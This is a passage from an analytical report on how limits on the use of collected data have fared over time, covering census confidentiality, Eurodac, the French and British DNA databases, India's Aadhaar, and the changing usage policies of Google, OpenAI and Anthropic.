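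Kenneth Prewitt, who headed the Bureau from 1998, explains in LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible* that these totals "revealed no one's individual identity" but showed the army which blocks to go to. The army did not need names from the census because it meant to remove everyone of Japanese ancestry.

The totals probably complied with the legal ban on disclosing individual answers, because they identified nobody. Section 1402 could not have authorised the earliest totals, because the work began before it passed. On 21 March 1942, days before the Act became law, Capt told Dedrick by telegram not to be hampered by "old Bureau habits, precedents, and practices". The totals are harder to reconcile with the clause in the 1929 law against using information to people's detriment. On a literal reading, officials broke it when they used people's census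 answers to find and expel them. A defender of the Bureau could reply that the clause protects only each person's own answers, not totals calculated from them.

| Release | What the Bureau supplied | Position in law |
|---|---|---|
| West Coast, early 1942 | Totals for small areas | Named nobody, but hard to reconcile with the clause on detriment |
| Washington, D.C., August 1943 | 79 names and addresses | Legal under section 1402 |

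The release that seems worse therefore had the firmer legal basis, but the totals contributed to far more harm because the government used them to force a whole population from its homes.

The Bureau may also have broken the rule on names. Charles Louis Kincannon, its director from 2002 to 2008, pointed out in *Comment on Article by Anderson and Seltzer* (2009) that the Bureau's archives hold two lists of its war work that include disclosures of microdata about people and businesses. In their reply, *Rejoinder* (2009), Anderson and Seltzer give the lists' full titles, which show that the lists cover December 1941 to November 1942. Any disclosure from the first few months of that period would have been illegal. Neither side dates the disclosures in this exchange, so it remains unclear whether any of them broke the rule.

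### Decades of denial

For years the Census Bureau used the internment of Japanese Americans as an example of how well the confidentiality law worked. A 1988 pamphlet said the War Department "could not obtain their names and addresses from the 1940 census" because the law forbade it. The pamphlet omitted that the law had stopped forbidding this in March 1942, though nobody has shown that the army did get names for the West Coast.

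In March 2000 Prewitt apologised for the Bureau's part in the internment and admitted that some of its documents had portrayed it as a protector of Japanese Americans' rights. He still thought no microdata had left the Bureau. In December 2006 the Bureau's deputy director, Hermann Habermann, wrote that, according to the documentary evidence, the Bureau had not violated the census law's confidentiality provisions. Anderson and Seltzer call this "technically correct but misleading", because section 1402 had changed the law. They released the Washington documents in March 2007, and Prewitt found the evidence convincing.

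Kincannon objects to any hint of a cover-up, and notes that the Census Bureau had kept the evidence in its own archives. Anderson and Seltzer reply that they never alleged an organised cover-up. They describe officials who disliked a disclosure and tried to limit the damage by putting as little as possible in writing. In 1958 the Justice Department forced the Bureau of Mines to open confidential oil company records. Peyton Stapp, an official who opposed this, proposed to object by telephone, since "the fewer people who know about this Interior case the better". Writing so little down protected public trust for a while, but it also let later officials repeat a false account in good faith.

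The public did not learn of the Washington list for 64 years. Because Congress had suspended the promise, the list was a use under an exception, not a breach. Disclosures from later decades may also remain undiscovered, since historians have had less time to search for them.

### The tables of Arab ancestry

In 2004 it emerged that the Bureau had given the Department of Homeland Security special tables from the 2000 census showing how many people of Arab ancestry lived in each five-digit postal code. The department said it wanted to know which languages to use on airport signs. Anderson and Seltzer dismiss that explanation as absurd. A Bureau official, Christa Jones, told Scientific American that the information was already public.

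The tables contained no names, so the Bureau kept its promise to individuals. Critics still compared them with the West Coast totals, because a security agency could use them to decide which neighbourhoods to watch. Nobody has shown that DHS used them this way, and the comparison with 1942 is about the risk rather than the outcome.

Anderson and Seltzer suggest that statisticians should stop dividing data into protected individual records and harmless totals. They add a category between the two, "meso data", meaning totals for areas small enough that someone could use them to target a vulnerable group. The category is useful but hard to turn into a rule, because officials also need local figures on race to enforce voting rights, and the same table can serve both purposes. A promise about what individual answers will never be used for does not cover meso data, and one that did would have to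 restrict what agencies may do with published statistics.

### Attempts to get the answers since 1947

Section 1402 lapsed at the end of March 1947 and the 1929 rule applied again, but other agencies had grown used to access. Late that year the Munitions Board asked for manufacturers' confidential returns. After long negotiations, officials agreed that the Bureau would release them only if the firms waived confidentiality. In 1948 a new Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, asked whether the ban applied to the heads of other government departments. In 1953 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, complained that the Bureau would give it only what the public could have.

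The Federal Trade Commission then bypassed the Census Bureau by demanding that the St. Regis Paper Company produce its own copies of its census forms. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not protect those copies. The ruling gave businesses a reason to leave frank estimates out of their answers, and in 1962 Congress extended the protection to copies.

In 1954 Congress placed the census laws, including the 1929 confidentiality rule, in Title 13 of the United States Code. Until 1976, however, the law still allowed the Bureau to give individual records to state governors and courts. Anderson (2022), in *The Missing History of the Disclosure of Individual Responses*, argues that the Bureau's public account does not properly explain when such practices ended. People who now cite an unbroken tradition of secrecy are wrongly assuming that the present law has always applied.

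The most dramatic test came on 13 August 1980, when four FBI agents arrived at a census office in Colorado Springs with a warrant to seize completed forms. They were investigating census workers who might have invented answers and claimed pay for them. An employee objected that the warrant did not override the confidentiality law, and alerted her superiors. Barabba reached the FBI's director, William Webster, and they agreed that the forms would stay in the Census Bureau's custody. The Census Bureau put them in a room with two locks and gave the FBI one key. Only census staff could go in, and only while an agent stood outside. Census staff interviewed the households again and gave the FBI a report on the discrepancies that revealed no confidential answers.

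Two years later, in *Baldrige v. Shapiro*, the Supreme Court held that even the Bureau's address lists were confidential. Essex County in New Jersey and the city of Denver had wanted the lists to check whether the 1980 census had missed people. The ruling is a strong one because it blocked a use that was harmless and arguably in residents' interest.

In each of these disputes the Bureau kept the answers, and Congress reversed the one serious defeat within about a year. It helped that the Bureau could cite a statute and had its own reason to resist, since it cannot do its work if people stop answering truthfully.

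### The position in 2025 and 2026

President Donald Trump's administration has not repealed the promise, but its 2025 transfers of tax records to immigration officers have made many people doubt that any federal confidentiality rule is safe. In February 2026 the House Oversight Democrats (2026) alleged that DHS intended to obtain sensitive data from individual agencies illegally. Their letter is partisan and does not identify any census answers that DHS has received. Trust was already limited in 2018, when 28 percent of people in a survey cited by Michigan Public (2025) were very or extremely concerned that the Bureau would not keep their answers confidential.

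An outsider with a powerful computer and enough detailed tables of published totals can sometimes work out individual answers. For the 2020 census, the Bureau therefore adopted differential privacy, a technique that adds small random errors to figures before publication. On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department banned such methods. *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products" (DAO 216-26)* (2026), published by APDU, an association of people who use public data, describes how the Bureau may now protect people only by publishing coarser figures or withholding them. APDU predicts less privacy, less useful data or both.

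So far the ban has disrupted the publication of data. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* reports that the Bureau has indefinitely delayed the one-year results of its largest household survey, and that its officials conceded in August that the ban will make it impossible to publish some figures. These problems are what we would expect if the Bureau is still obeying Title 13, which forbids it to identify individuals, even indirectly.

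The department said its aim was accuracy. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Data Privacy Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) suggests another motive. It quotes the Center for Renewing America, a conservative think tank, which complained that differential privacy makes it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals" even if the census asks about citizenship. The remark shows that at least one supporter of the ban wants census data to reveal who is a citizen, but it does not establish that the department does.

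The administration also wants to ask more sensitive questions. It planned to include a citizenship question in a 2026 field test (Axios, *Trump officials push citizenship question in test survey for 2030 census*, 2026). In September the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) proposed new rules on whom to count in 2030. According to Schneider's *Millions wouldn't be counted and race & ethnicity data wouldn't be gathered* (2026), the rules would exclude unauthorised immigrants and others without a green card from the numbers that determine seats in Congress, and the form might ask about legal status.

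Asking the question would not break the promise, which restricts what information the Bureau gives out. Nor would checking answers against tax and other government records, a proposal that MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation, opposes. The Bureau would be receiving those records, as it received DHS records on citizenship around 2020. In October 2026 the Bureau did announce that it would share business data with the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates national income (reported in The Census Project's *FRN on Census Bureau Data Sharing with BEA*, 2026). That agency also produces statistics, so the transfer is a much smaller step than giving names to the police.

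A question on legal status would nevertheless make confidentiality matter more, because the Bureau would then hold a list that immigration officers would want. Only an ordinary statute would keep it from them, and the National Archives does not open census records until 72 years after the count. Someone who answers in 2030 is therefore relying on every Congress until 2102 to leave that statute alone, and Congress changed the confidentiality rule two years after the 1940 census.

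## What happened to fingerprints and DNA collected for one purpose?

Fingerprints and DNA profiles can help the police identify a stranger from a trace left at a crime scene, so the police have a reason to want these records no matter who collected them. The European Union (EU) gave the police access to asylum seekers' fingerprints after about 12 years. France and the United Kingdom added more and more people to their DNA databases, though a court ruling later led the United Kingdom to delete over a million profiles. India has kept the police from using the fingerprints in Aadhaar, its identity system, but has dropped its assurance that nobody would need an Aadhaar number.

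### Eurodac: from one purpose to ten

The Dublin Convention of 1990 made a single member state responsible for examining each asylum claim. Governments therefore needed to know whether an applicant had already applied elsewhere, perhaps under another name. In 2000, the Council of the European Union created Eurodac, a central fingerprint database, to check this (*Council Regulation (EC) No 2725/2000*). The regulation's first article allowed officials to process the data "only for the purposes" listed in one article of the Convention, all of which concerned asylum claims.

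Member states had to send Eurodac the fingerprints of everyone aged 14 or over who applied for asylum or was caught crossing the EU's external border irregularly. Eurodac held no names. The limit on purposes covered only the central database, so a country could still put the prints it had taken into its own databases and use them for other purposes, if its own law allowed.

Eurodac began operating in 2003. In November 2005, the European Commission suggested letting security authorities search it for terrorists and serious criminals who had applied for asylum. By 2009, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy watchdog, was reviewing a formal proposal to allow such searches. EDPS (2009) quotes a passage from the proposal acknowledging that they would change Eurodac's purpose. The EU adopted a later version in June 2013, and police searches began on 20 July 2015.

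The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 603/2013* (2013) describes police access to asylum seekers' fingerprints as "a change of the original purpose" and an interference with the right to private life. This was hardly function creep in Koops's sense, since lawmakers debated the change for years and openly called it a change. They argued that a fingerprint may be the only evidence at a crime scene, and that only another country's asylum authorities may know who left it.

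The European Data Protection Supervisor, Peter Hustinx, replied in *EURODAC* (2012) that the existence of the data did not justify a new use. European police could already search one another's fingerprint files, and the Commission had not shown that this was insufficient. He also thought the proposal unfair because, if an asylum seeker and a citizen with clean records each left a print at a crime scene, the police could identify only the asylum seeker. Privacy International's *The EURODAC debate* treats the issue as whether authorities may break promises they made when they collected the data.

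The change went ahead despite these objections, but the final law included safeguards of the kind Hustinx had requested. The police needed reasonable grounds to think a search would substantially help with a specific case of terrorism or serious crime. They first had to search their national fingerprint files, those of other member states and the EU's visa database. A separate authority had to approve each request, although it could belong to the same organisation as the investigators and could check urgent requests afterwards.

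The police have made little use of their access. The yearly figures in *Eurodac Annual Statistics 2025*, published by eu-LISA, the agency that runs the database, add up to 6,671 searches by national forces and 2,586 by Europol, the EU's police agency, in ten and a half years. In 2025 the national forces made 362 searches and got 35 hits. Hungary got 16 of those hits from only six searches, so there can be more hits than people identified. The figures do not show whether any hit solved a crime. The small numbers may mean that the safeguards work, or that Hustinx was right to doubt the need for police access.

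The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358* (2024) went much further. It lists ten purposes, including controlling irregular immigration, protecting children and supporting two other border databases. The table compares the three laws.

| | 2000 law | 2013 law | 2024 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use from | 2003 | July 2015 | June 2026 |
| Purposes | Handling asylum claims | Asylum claims, terrorism and serious crime | Ten, including immigration control |
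| Minimum age | 14 | 14 | 6 |
| Biometric data | Fingerprints | Fingerprints | Fingerprints and face images |
| Name and nationality | No | No | Yes, with a copy of an identity document |
| Storage for asylum applicants | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Storage for irregular border crossers | 2 years | 18 months | 5 years |
| Storage for people found staying illegally | None, comparison only | None, comparison only | 5 years |

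The new law also covers resettled refugees and people rescued at sea, and lets officials flag someone as a possible security threat. It makes police searches easier by letting officers skip the other fingerprint files if a shared EU identity index shows that Eurodac holds the person's data. In 2012 Hustinx wanted the law to state clearly that nobody could send the data to countries outside the EU. The 2024 law contains such a ban, but allows exceptions when officials need help identifying someone they want to deport, as long as they don't reveal that the person applied for asylum.

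The new Eurodac system started on 12 June 2026 (Council of the European Union, *Eurodac*). Eleven days earlier, only 11 of the 27 member states had reported being fully ready, and Slovenia passed the law it needed after the launch (Biometric Update, *Eurodac rollout exposes uneven readiness across EU*). A technical fault also disrupted the service in several countries at launch (Biometric Update, *EU rolls out new Eurodac system with facial biometrics, interoperability*). Every country must now arrange a yearly independent inspection of police access, including a sample of the requests (UODO, Poland's data protection office, *The new Eurodac is coming into force*, 2026). The inspections should eventually show more about how the police use the data than counts of searches and hits can.

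Eurodac held 7.1 million sets of fingerprints at the end of 2025, down from the 7.7 million reported in eu-LISA's *Eurodac Annual Statistics Report 2024*. The ten-year storage limit probably explains the fall. In 2015, during the refugee crisis, member states submitted the fingerprints of almost 1.2 million asylum applicants. Those records were expiring in 2025, and only 686,054 new ones arrived that year. The storage limit has therefore kept Eurodac smaller even as its purposes multiplied.

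The 2024 law still permits processing "only for the purposes" set out in it and in six other EU laws. The rules have included the word "only" since 2000, but they now allow far more uses.

### France: from sex offenders to suspects

The French and British DNA databases have served the police from the start, so the limit that mattered was on whose DNA they held. France created its national file, the FNAEG, with a law of 17 June 1998 on sexual offences and the protection of minors. A limit on whose DNA was held was weaker than a promise never to use the databases for some purpose, because it defined who belonged in the file at the time but did not rule out adding other people later.

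The Ministère de la Justice's *Mission d'inspection sur l'exploitation des empreintes génétiques dans une affaire impliquant A* (2025) lists the extensions of France's DNA file. In November 2001, Parliament extended it to people convicted of serious crimes against people and property. In March 2003, Parliament extended it to many lesser offences, and to suspects as well as convicts. In the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 6930*, an interior minister explains that the file keeps the DNA profiles of suspects against whom there is serious or consistent evidence. When the evidence is weaker, the police can compare a suspect's profile with the file but may not store it.

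Later laws extended the DNA file to offenders whom courts had found not criminally responsible (2010) and to unidentified bodies (2011), and allowed searches for a suspect's relatives (2016). In 2021 the government allowed use of the file to identify victims of disasters and military operations, and Parliament let it include DNA from consenting relatives of missing people.

The decision to include suspects had the largest effect on the size of the file. The table uses ministers' answers to members of parliament, including the yearly figures in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 79728*.

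| Date | Convicted people | Stored suspects | Convicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | 147,122 | 315,928 | 32% |
| January 2010 | 280,399 | 934,112 | 23% |
| January 2015 | 472,505 | 2,280,448 | 17% |

By January 2025 the file covered 4,368,268 people. The deputy Marc Le Fur had mentioned an initial target of 400,000 profiles in an earlier question about the file's funding (Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 55882*).

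Some people listed in the file as suspects may since have been convicted or acquitted. In 2015 the interior ministry could not count those acquitted, because the courts did not tell the file's managers how cases ended. Suspects could ask a prosecutor to delete a profile that was no longer needed, but the managers had no list of acquitted people to work from.

### Britain: a limit lost and partly restored

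When the United Kingdom set up its National DNA Database in 1995, police in England and Wales had to destroy a suspect's DNA if the case ended without a conviction. In 2000 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, let prosecutors in a rape case use a match with a profile that the police should have destroyed after the defendant was acquitted of burglary. Parliament abolished the duty to destroy DNA in such cases the following year. From 2004 the police could also take DNA from anyone they arrested for a recordable offence, broadly one that can lead to prison, and keep it indefinitely.

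Two people from Sheffield challenged the policy. Police arrested S., an eleven-year-old boy, for attempted robbery in 2001, and a court acquitted him. They arrested Michael Marper on suspicion of harassing his partner, but the couple reconciled and prosecutors dropped the case. S. and Marper both asked the police to destroy their fingerprints and DNA, and the police refused.

On 4 December 2008, in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that keeping the fingerprints and DNA of two people who had not been convicted violated their right to private life. The judges objected to the policy's "blanket and indiscriminate" nature, which treated a child cleared of attempted robbery much like a convicted murderer. They accepted that the police could have a DNA database.

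Parliament responded with the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012. In England and Wales the police must now generally delete the profile of anyone they arrest but do not convict, though they can keep it for some years if they charged the person with a serious offence. The authorities deleted more than 1.7 million profiles under the Act, which restored much of the original limit 11 years after Parliament abolished it.

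The database nevertheless kept growing. It held nearly seven million profiles of individuals in 2012, before most of the deletions, and 7,404,888 in March 2025, according to the Forensic Information Databases Strategy Board (2025), which oversees it. About 17 percent are duplicates, so the Board estimates that the profiles belong to 6.15 million people. In the year to March 2025, police forces added 335,933 profiles and 157,392 were deleted, compared with 146,080 deleted the year before (Forensic Information Databases Strategy Board, *Forensic Information Databases annual report 2023 to 2024*). The Act changed whose profiles the police could keep, but they could still add newly convicted people.

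### How many crimes do the databases solve?

The police have a good case that DNA databases are useful. In the year to March 2025, 65.7 percent of the crime-scene profiles that British police loaded matched a person already in the database. Routine searches linked people to 529 rapes and 460 homicides or attempted murders. In 2024, France's DNA database matched traces to people 57,793 times and identified 41,112 individuals.

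A match may not solve a crime. The person may have left the DNA innocently, or the police may have suspected them already. More importantly, the totals cannot show what each extension added, because they include matches that much narrower rules would also have produced, such as those to convicted burglars. In *S. and Marper* the British government cited thousands of offences that it had linked to people whose profiles it would once have destroyed. The judges replied that the figures did not show how many convictions had depended on keeping those profiles, or that the police needed to keep them forever.

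Police in England and Wales compare the DNA of everyone they arrest with all unsolved crime-scene profiles before they delete the profiles of innocent people. Deletion therefore rules out only matches with traces loaded later. The database still had a high match rate more than a decade after the 2012 Act, which suggests that police did not need to keep the profile of everyone they had ever arrested to achieve one, although the deletions may have prevented some convictions.

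In July 2010, police near Paris arrested a man for filming up women's skirts in a supermarket and took his DNA. In November, France's DNA file matched it with blood from an attempted rape in 1999. Under the file's original 1998 rules, the man would not have been in it, because he had received only a 100-euro fine in an out-of-court settlement. The match shows that adding people suspected of lesser offences, though it went beyond those rules, can help with the kind of crime for which France created the file.

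But nobody acted on the match until 2022. The file's managers had sent it by ordinary post to a magistrate who had left the court years before, and inspectors could not establish whether the letter arrived. In 2024 a court convicted the man of repeatedly raping his wife between 2011 and 2020, rapes he committed after the match. The investigation of the 1999 attack was still open in July 2025. The Ministère de la Justice's *Publication du rapport d’inspection sur l’exploitation des empreintes génétiques* (2026) announced that courts would receive all matches electronically from February 2026.

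### Aadhaar: one promise kept and another lost

India's Aadhaar is a 12-digit number linked to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. Any resident can enrol, including children. The Unique Identification Authority of India has issued more than 1.3 billion of these numbers since 2010, mainly so that people could prove their identity and collect state benefits without anyone else claiming in their name.

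In an ordinary Aadhaar check, a bank or ration shop sends UIDAI a person's Aadhaar number and fingerprint, and UIDAI confirms whether they match. Police who have a print from an unknown person need to compare it with everyone's. UIDAI already makes this kind of comparison to stop people from enrolling twice, so the barrier to police searches is mostly legal.

The first major test followed the rape of a seven-year-old girl at a school in Goa in 2013. The Central Bureau of Investigation, a national police agency, had fingerprints from the scene, and a local court ordered UIDAI to hand over the biometric data of everyone enrolled in the state. UIDAI challenged the order, and on 24 March 2014 the Supreme Court barred it from giving anyone's biometrics to another agency without that person's written consent. The Supreme Court protected a second promise in the same order, that Aadhaar was voluntary,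 by ruling that no one otherwise entitled to a service could be denied it for lacking an Aadhaar number.

Parliament wrote the first promise into the Aadhaar Act of 2016. Section 29 forbids sharing "core biometric information", meaning fingerprints and iris scans, with anyone "for any reason whatsoever". The definition excludes photographs, and a court can order the release of identity information other than core biometrics. A national-security exception lifts the Act's separate ban on using core biometrics for other purposes, but not the ban on sharing them.

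In June 2018 the head of India's National Crime Records Bureau called for limited police access to Aadhaar to identify first-time offenders and unknown bodies. UIDAI, which runs Aadhaar, replied that the Aadhaar Act did not allow it. In 2022 Parliament instead gave the police wider powers to take fingerprints and iris scans from people they arrest and to keep the records for 75 years. There is no publicly confirmed case of UIDAI giving the police core biometrics, though a secret disclosure would be hard to detect.

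The promise that Aadhaar would be voluntary fared much worse. The 2016 Act let the government require Aadhaar for benefits paid from central funds, and a 2017 law required it for filing tax returns. The government also told people to link their bank accounts and mobile phones to their Aadhaar numbers. In September 2018 the Supreme Court upheld the requirements for benefits and tax but struck down those for banks and phones. In 2019 Parliament let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar again for customers who chose it, but people still need it to get subsidised food or file a tax return.

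The promises differed in how many bodies could break them. Only UIDAI held the central biometric records, and the law specified what it could not do with them. But any ministry could require the Aadhaar number for its own service, and like the American agencies that adopted the Social Security number, each had an incentive to use a number that someone else had already paid to issue. The police could also build their own biometric collection instead of using UIDAI's.

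### Why searchable databases grow in two directions

These databases grew by taking in more people and by serving more purposes, and each kind of growth strengthens the case for the other. Suppose the police check *T* traces against the database each year, and it contains the right person for a share *p* of them. They can then expect about *pT* matches. Entering more people raises *p*, and allowing searches for more kinds of case raises *T*. Permitting 1,000 more searches yields about 300 extra matches if *p* is 0.3, but about 600 if *p* is 0.6. A database that already covers many people is therefore more attractive to new users, and their searches become a reason to enter more people.

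Collections outside the police feel the same pull, as investigators' interest in Sweden's newborn blood samples and in consumer DNA companies shows.

The formula also suggests a limit to expanding the database. Convicted burglars are more likely than most people to leave traces at future burglaries, so the first entries raise *p* quickly. Later entries include more people who will never commit a crime, so they raise it less, but the intrusion on each person does not shrink in the same way. An official who counts only total matches will always favour a larger database. Comparing the matches from the latest group with the number of people in it may give that official a reason to stop.

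The complaint that a database is unfair can become an argument for expanding it. In 2007 the English appeal judge Stephen Sedley, troubled that ethnic minorities were overrepresented in the British DNA database, proposed including the whole population and every visitor. Hustinx also objected to unequal treatment, because police access to Eurodac singled out asylum seekers, but the obvious remedy there was to keep the police out.

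Some new uses of a DNA database can identify people who are not in it. In a familial search, the police look for profiles that partly match a DNA trace, because these may belong to the unknown person's parents, children or siblings. A person who has never given the police DNA can therefore be found because a brother was arrested. British police ran 39 familial searches in the year to March 2025, each with special approval.

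## What have AI companies promised, and how long did it last?

Many of the limits on census answers and fingerprints were laws, so changing them took a vote or a court ruling. AI companies have mostly published their limits on web pages that they can rewrite themselves. Google promised in 2018 not to pursue AI for weapons and dropped the promise about six years and eight months later. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, deleted its ban on military use in January 2024. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ended its ban on political campaigning after two years, though it has kept several other bans since 2023.

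Google's promise covered its own conduct. OpenAI and Anthropic put theirs in usage policies, which list what customers may not do with their models. If a customer secretly breaks such a rule, the company has not broken its promise, because it promised only not to knowingly allow the use.

Both companies also warn readers that the rules will change. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) says that the company revises its policies partly so that they are not "overly restrictive", and Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) calls that company's policy "a living document". On Owens's view, these warnings may mean that the companies have promised nothing. On Atiyah's view, a flat ban still counts as a promise because people can reasonably expect the company to turn away an army or a political campaign, though the warnings mean they can perhaps not expect this for long.

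### Google's list of applications it would not pursue

Google's promise grew out of Project Maven, a US defence programme that used AI to identify military targets. Many people, including Google's own employees, objected to its work on the programme under a contract with the Department of Defense. Google did not renew the contract and made a set of commitments instead, according to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a statement by the American privacy group EPIC. Google published these commitments in June 2018 as part of its AI Principles. They appeared under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", as Bicheno (2025) notes in *If you don't like Google's AI principles, well it has others*.

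Google's list of AI applications it would not pursue had four entries: weapons, surveillance, technologies likely to cause "overall harm", and uses that contravene principles of international law and human rights. The weapons entry was specific enough for outsiders to check, but the "overall harm" entry was not. According to EPIC, the surveillance entry covered only certain systems. The list restricted applications rather than customers, so Google could still sell office software to an army without breaking it.

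On 4 February 2025, Google removed its list of uses it had ruled out for AI, which included weapons and surveillance. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reports that the list was still online on 30 January. *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) confirmed the change by comparing the page with screenshots. When the reporters asked Google about it, a spokesperson sent a blog post that the company had published the same day. Bicheno remarks that the post did not draw attention to the removal.

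In the post, Google's executives wrote that AI had "evolved rapidly" since 2018, that democracies should lead its development, and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security. EFF, a digital rights organisation that condemned the change, quoted the passage on national security. These are reasons for Google to do more work for democratic governments, but they don't explain why it removed the entry on international law and human rights, which democratic governments are supposed to respect.

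Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that Google removed the promise weeks after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended President Donald Trump's inauguration. The timing is suggestive but weak evidence of a motive. People who object to Google building weapons can no longer quote its own commitment against it, as employees could for more than six years, but the removal does not show that Google went on to build any.

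### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI prohibited activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as separate examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reports that the replacement policy still barred customers from using the service to harm themselves or others and gave developing or using weapons as an example, but no longer mentioned "military and warfare".

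OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix gave two explanations for the policy change. Felix first said that people all over the world now used the company's tools, and that a broad principle such as "Don't harm others" was easy for them to remember and apply. In a later email, Felix added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, and mentioned cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A spokesperson quoted by the technology news site Verdict said this work was already under way and that it had been unclear whether the old policy allowed it.

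The second explanation is more convincing. The DARPA project gave the company a practical reason to change the text. Few readers can have found the word "military" hard to understand, and removing it made the policy less clear. When The Intercept asked whether the new rule against harm covered all military use, Felix did not answer directly.

That project also makes it hard to date the first exception. If it began before 10 January and counted as military work, OpenAI had allowed an exception while the ban was still in force. But the project was meant to protect open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on, and the ban appeared under a heading about physical harm. OpenAI could therefore reasonably have thought the ban did not apply.

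Critics were more worried about what else the new wording would allow. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who specialises in the safety of autonomous systems, observed that the old policy ruled out military activity whether or not it was legal, while the new one emphasised compliance with the law. Much of what armies do is lawful, so such a rule restricts them far less. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman pointed to the difference between "military" and "weapons". A model that helps a headquarters plan supply routes is part of the system that puts weapons to use, even though it is not a weapon itself.

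OpenAI might answer that a ban on all military use would have prevented a lot of harmless work. The Intercept found signs that US military personnel were already using customised versions of ChatGPT for paperwork. In 2023 it had also asked OpenAI whether it would enforce the ban, and the company would not say. The ban may therefore have been weak in practice before it ended.

It is not clear when the ban began. It was in force at some point in 2023, when The Intercept asked about it. On 15 February that year OpenAI had merged its rules into a single document and added detail on industries it considered high-risk. If the ban dates from that revision, it lasted just under 11 months.

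### What a changelog can date

OpenAI publishes a dated list of revisions at the end of its usage policies. It has 14 entries, from 26 February 2021 to 21 October 2026. The mean gap between entries is 159 days, but the median is 103 because a few long gaps raise the mean. All the long gaps are recent. Up to February 2023, OpenAI revised the rules every 80 days on average, often to adjust details such as whether developers could build tweet generators. Since then, the average gap has been 336 days.

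| Revision | Days since the previous one | OpenAI's description, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2023 | 98 | One set of policies, with more detail on high-risk industries |
| 10 January 2024 | 329 | Clearer, with more guidance for particular services |
| 29 January 2025 | 385 | Clearer about what the law prohibits |
| 29 October 2025 | 273 | One set of policies for all products |
| 21 October 2026 | 357 | Clearer limits on training other models; national security principles included |

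OpenAI's changelog entry for 10 January 2024 covers the revision that ended the military ban, but the word "military" does not appear in that entry or in any of the other 13. Someone who relied on the changelog would know that OpenAI had revised its rules that day, but not that a promise had ended.

On average, a promise lasts longer than the gap between revisions, because most rules survive most revisions. If a company revises its policy every *g* days, and each revision has the same chance *q* of removing a particular ban, the ban will last an average of 1/*q* revisions, or *g*/*q* days. With OpenAI's recent gap of 336 days, a ban would last about four and a half years on average if *q* were one in five, and about 18 years if it were one in twenty. *g* can be read from the changelog, but estimating *q* would require a list of every ban in every version.

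The formula shows why regular revision matters. A statute stays the same until someone finds the time and the votes to change it, as officials who wanted census answers before 1942 discovered. An AI company that reviews its policy every year reconsiders each ban even if nobody campaigns for it to do so. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) confirms that the company revises its policy each year.

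Anthropic and OpenAI now give notice before changing their usage policies. Anthropic published its latest policy 35 days before it took effect, and OpenAI allowed 30 days. By contrast, OpenAI removed its ban on military use without announcing it. A month gives customers time to adapt and critics time to object, but the company alone decides whether to act on the objections.

### Anthropic's rules on political campaigning

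Anthropic loosened its rules on political use in stages. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), the first of five versions, took effect on 15 September 2023 and prohibited businesses from "creating targeted campaigns to influence the outcome of elections or referendums" and from political advocacy and lobbying.

The next version, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), took effect on 6 June 2024 and extended the ban to all users. It prohibited using Claude to promote a candidate, a party or a position on an issue, or to influence officials' decisions on legislation. Read literally, it prevented a parents' group from asking Claude to help with a letter to the council about a road crossing.

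Anthropic dropped the broad ban on 15 September 2025, exactly two years after it introduced the first version. It said it had adopted the ban because nobody knew how AI-generated content would affect democracy, and that the risks remained. But users had complained that the ban also obstructed policy research, civic education and political writing. The new rules prohibited deception, disruption of elections, and the targeting of voters. Anthropic said they allowed legitimate debate while prohibiting activity that was "misleading or invasive".

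On 12 November 2026, Anthropic also dropped its rule on targeting. The deleted text barred "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data" (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*). A campaign can now ask Claude to tailor a message to each voter using what the campaign knows about that person, as long as it does not deceive voters or break Anthropic's other rules.

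The case for the 2025 change is strong, because the old rule banned a great deal of ordinary political speech. That argument doesn't justify deleting the ban on targeting in 2026, because the broad ban was already gone and Anthropic had considered targeting separately and decided to keep prohibiting it. Campaigns have long tailored their messages to different voters, and one can argue that the real harm comes from lying to them, but both points applied equally 14 months earlier, when Anthropic kept the ban on targeting.

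Coverage of the revision was contradictory. *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (Shanklin, 2026) reported that Anthropic was tightening its election policy before the American midterm elections. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German guide for software teams, listed the end of the ban on personalised targeting. Both were partly right. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now forbids mass automated calls to voters that hide their artificial origin, and content that falsely appears to come from a candidate or election authority. Anthropic also waited until nine days after the midterms to put the new text into effect, so the ban on targeting covered that campaign until it ended.

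OpenAI and Anthropic both still list political campaigning and lobbying among their prohibited uses. They compete for many of the same customers, who presumably find the rule equally inconvenient at either company. Commercial pressure may push companies towards looser rules, but it has not made either drop this ban.

### Exceptions in private contracts

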